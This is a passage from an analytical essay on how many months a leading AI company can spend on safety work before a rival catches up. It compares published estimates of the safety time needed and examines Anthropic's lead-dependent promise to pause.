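The nearest rival is usually the one to plan for, but a leader that only wants to prevent a catastrophe could plan for the nearest careless rival instead. A leader overtaken by an equally careful rival would lose customers and influence, but AI would be no more dangerous. However, companies are poor judges of how careful their rivals are, because a company that wants to keep racing has a reason to consider them careless.

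The speed-up of 1.5 is lower than the doubling at Anthropic because Moonshot has fewer chips for experiments. Even Anthropic's figure is uncertain. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

A leader that paused for the full 6.6 months would have roughly even odds of being overtaken. To find a safer figure, it can ask how much each uncertain quantity changes the catch-up time when the others stay at their central values:

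| Quantity | Bad case | Central | Good case | Catch-up time, bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, in points | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 to 8.9 months |
| Speed-up of Moonshot's research | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.9 to 9.9 months |
| Share of progress lost for lack of anything to copy | none | a quarter | half | 4.9 to 9.9 months |

If everything went badly, Moonshot would catch up in 2.4 months, and if everything went well, in 20. Both are unlikely. Suppose the three quantities are independent and there is a one-in-ten chance that each turns out worse than its bad case. The errors then partly cancel, and the catch-up time that Moonshot has a one-in-ten chance of beating is

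6.6 × e^(−√(0.44² + 0.29² + 0.29²)) ≈ 3.6 months

Each number under the root is the logarithm of the ratio of the central catch-up time to the bad-case time. Using the bad case for all three quantities at once would be far more cautious than a one-in-ten risk requires.

The leader can't spend all of the 3.6 months on safety. If it paused until Moonshot caught up, it would have to build its next system in a race with no lead. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap reserves part of the lead for a similar reason.

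### What changes the answer most

The size of the spendable lead depends most on the choice of rival. If Anthropic had paused alone, its spendable lead would have been zero, because it would have had to plan for OpenAI, whose best model was about as good. No realistic correction to the capability scores makes up for a domestic rival that continues development.

If the American companies do pause together, how long they can spend on safety depends heavily on how much risk they accept. If they accept even odds of being overtaken, they could spend 5.1 months instead of 2.1. If they need to reserve three months for a new training run instead of six weeks, the 2.1 months shrink to 18 days. Using the catch-up time instead of the lag changes the result by only half a month here, but it would matter more if Moonshot were much slower or faster than the American companies.

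Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, Amodei suggested a similar ratio in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, perhaps it could spend six months of that lead on making its own AI safe. He offered this ratio of one quarter only as an illustration. He now writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so at the same ratio the United States could rarely spend more than 1.5 to 3 months. The 2.1 months in the example falls within that range.

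### How much time people think safety needs

Two months is far less than most plans require. Greenblatt sets out five plans, each for a different level of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and he estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he estimates the risk at 75 percent.

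AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also describes a ten-year delay. In this scenario, which the group recommends, the American and Chinese governments jointly postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

An older estimate comes from a list written in July 2017. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes a hypothetical team that could have its AI improving itself within a year if the team ignored the dangers, then lists discoveries that would force it to stop and rebuild. For example, the team may want an alarm for certain thoughts but find that it can't read the system's thoughts at all. Or people may be able to trick the system so easily that protecting it takes many months. The introduction, added later, concludes that a safety-conscious group needs more than a year of lead time, including any lead from unpublished ideas, and enough security to avoid losing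 that lead immediately.

| Source | Time for safety | How developers would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A | About 10 years | International agreement |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | Action by the US government |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | The leading company's own lead |
| AI 2040 alignment roadmap | Most of a 1–12 month lead | The leading company's own lead |
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Coordination among companies and governments |
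| Lifland | Many years | Probably international agreement |
| *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* | More than a year | A large advantage in resources, and secrecy |

The 2.1 months in the example are at the bottom of Plan C's range, even though the example assumes that every leading American company pauses. Plan B's one to three years exceed the whole central estimate of 6.6 months, so the US government could provide that much time only if it also slowed China down. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would cover the lower part of Plan B's range, but it doesn't exist yet.

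Some safety measures barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that means 2 percent less effective compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lead shrinks by about three days. The larger amounts of lead time are for research that nobody has done yet.

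### Why the estimates differ

Some of the figures describe how much time is available and others how much is needed. Greenblatt's 2 to 9 months and the roadmap's 1 to 12 months are estimates of the time a leading company might have. The roadmap doesn't claim that this is enough, and it expects a company with so little time to accept substantial risks. Lifland instead considers how long it would take to make the risk very small. He says it would take many years, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long."

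People also disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today and halves at regular intervals. Reducing it to 1 percent takes about 4.3 halvings. If the risk halves every three months, that takes about 13 months, which is within Amodei's year or two. If it halves once a year, it takes more than four years. A leader willing to accept a 10 percent risk would need only one halving in either case. Amodei and Lifland disagree about both the pace of research and the goal. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work.

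How much safety work a month allows also differs between plans. The roadmap puts most of its time at Min-H, where AIs could speed up safety research far more than they do today. Amodei's extra time comes before AI reaches critical levels, when AIs help less. The 2017 list assumes that developers have already spent years choosing designs that are easier to align. A company that hasn't done so would need more than the year mentioned in the list. Its author later warned that the list covers only a small part of the problem. Developers might see that their system wants to kill everyone but have no idea how to fix it, and extra months wouldn't help unless someone knew how to use them.

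Waiting also has downsides, which most of these plans leave out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and aging. In his model, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. The longest delays make sense when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if research is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Even the longest delays are usually less than ten years.

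Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He has argued in earlier work that giving weight to all future generations can justify much longer delays. His basic model also leaves out rivals, so it describes how long people might want to wait rather than how long a leader can wait. For many parameter settings, he favors moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is close to the roadmap's plan.

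### Does it matter where the lead came from?

The size of a lead may be the wrong measure, because two leads of the same size can have opposite effects on safety. A lead can grow because rivals slow down or because the leader speeds up. The two developers who were six months apart were at steps 12 and 6, each gaining one step a month. If AI becomes dangerous at step 24, the leader could get there in 12 months and the follower in 18. If the leader stops just short of step 24, everyone has 18 months to prepare.

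If something delays the follower by six months, the lead doubles to 12 months and everyone has 24 months to prepare. If the leader jumps six steps ahead instead, the lead also doubles, but the follower still reaches step 24 after 18 months, so the jump adds no time to prepare. It does let researchers spend more of those 18 months with nearly dangerous systems, which are the most useful to study. But if the leader's success spurs the follower to reach step 24 in 15 months, everyone has three months less to prepare than before, even though the lead has grown from six months to nine.

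One reply is that this argument is about how to gain a lead. A leader deciding whether to pause can't change how it got ahead, but it still has to know how long it can stop. Another reply is that the calculation can account for the source of the lead. A follower that depends on copying will slow down during a pause, which the fourth step allows for. A lead that rests on one secret method needs a larger margin for leaks than one that rests on chips. The leader can also forecast the lead it will have at the dangerous level instead of using today's lead.

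These replies work for a leader deciding how long to pause. They don't justify racing to build a bigger lead for later, since racing can make rivals go faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field." He still thinks being ahead helps, because a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and could influence their safety practices from second place. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei favored export controls because they widen the gap by holding China back, whereas accelerating leaves less time to be careful.

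### The cost of getting it wrong

A leader that overestimates its lead pauses for too long, and a less careful rival passes it. If it underestimates the lead, it resumes before finishing safety work it had time for. If the catch-up time in the example really is 6.6 months, a leader that keeps six weeks in reserve could pause for 5.1 months. By pausing for only 2.1, it gives up three months of safety work. If AI doubles the speed of safety research, those three months would have produced as much as six months without AI.

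Another month of pause is worthwhile as long as

benefit of a month's safety work > chance of being overtaken in that month × harm of being overtaken

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives example figures for the harm of being overtaken. In the example, things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only about 60 percent if anyone else in the race does. Being overtaken therefore lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points. If a month of safety work raises that chance by two points, pausing is worthwhile until the monthly chance of being overtaken reaches 10 percent. Assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that happens after about 3.4 months, close to the cautious value of 3.6 months.

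If the rival's odds are only five points worse than the leader's, pausing is still worthwhile until the monthly chance reaches 40 percent. The more a company trusts itself over its rivals, the shorter the pause it can justify. Its opinion of its rivals therefore matters as much as its estimate of the lead, and outsiders have even more reason to check that opinion.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily a leader can correct them. If the follower turns out to be slower than expected, the leader can extend its pause, but once the follower has overtaken it, the leader can't get back the time it spent. A leader should therefore start with a short pause and extend it if evidence shows that the follower is slow enough to allow it. This works only if the leader can restart quickly and learns about the follower's progress in time. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses can do more harm than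 good.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down while ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a promise in its safety policy with a weaker one that depends on having a lead. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Some people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did, and saw the change as breaking that promise.

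Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Two conditions must hold:

- It has developed a "highly capable" model or will do so imminently.
- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model."

The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead." The policy doesn't define this in months or any other unit, or specify whether unreleased models count.

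"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On November 10, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of Anthropic's research.

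The first condition may therefore hold soon, if it doesn't already. The second almost certainly doesn't hold, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the evidence points the other way. OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's, and Amodei writes that AI has begun to speed up AI research across the industry.

The burden of proof also favors continuing. The promise doesn't apply if Anthropic is unsure whether it is ahead, and it can lapse if Anthropic is ahead but starts to doubt its lead. In the example, a leader that estimates its lead at 6.6 months, or 3.6 months on a cautious estimate, could reasonably call that lead significant or not.

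A second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay its own work until it does. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in that situation. It clarified in April that it can do so whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and it adds in the policy that it would strongly consider it. The delays it announced in November were voluntary, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can't hold a company to voluntary choices, but they could check whether it kept a promise that specified the rivals, the way of measuring the lead and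 the number of months.
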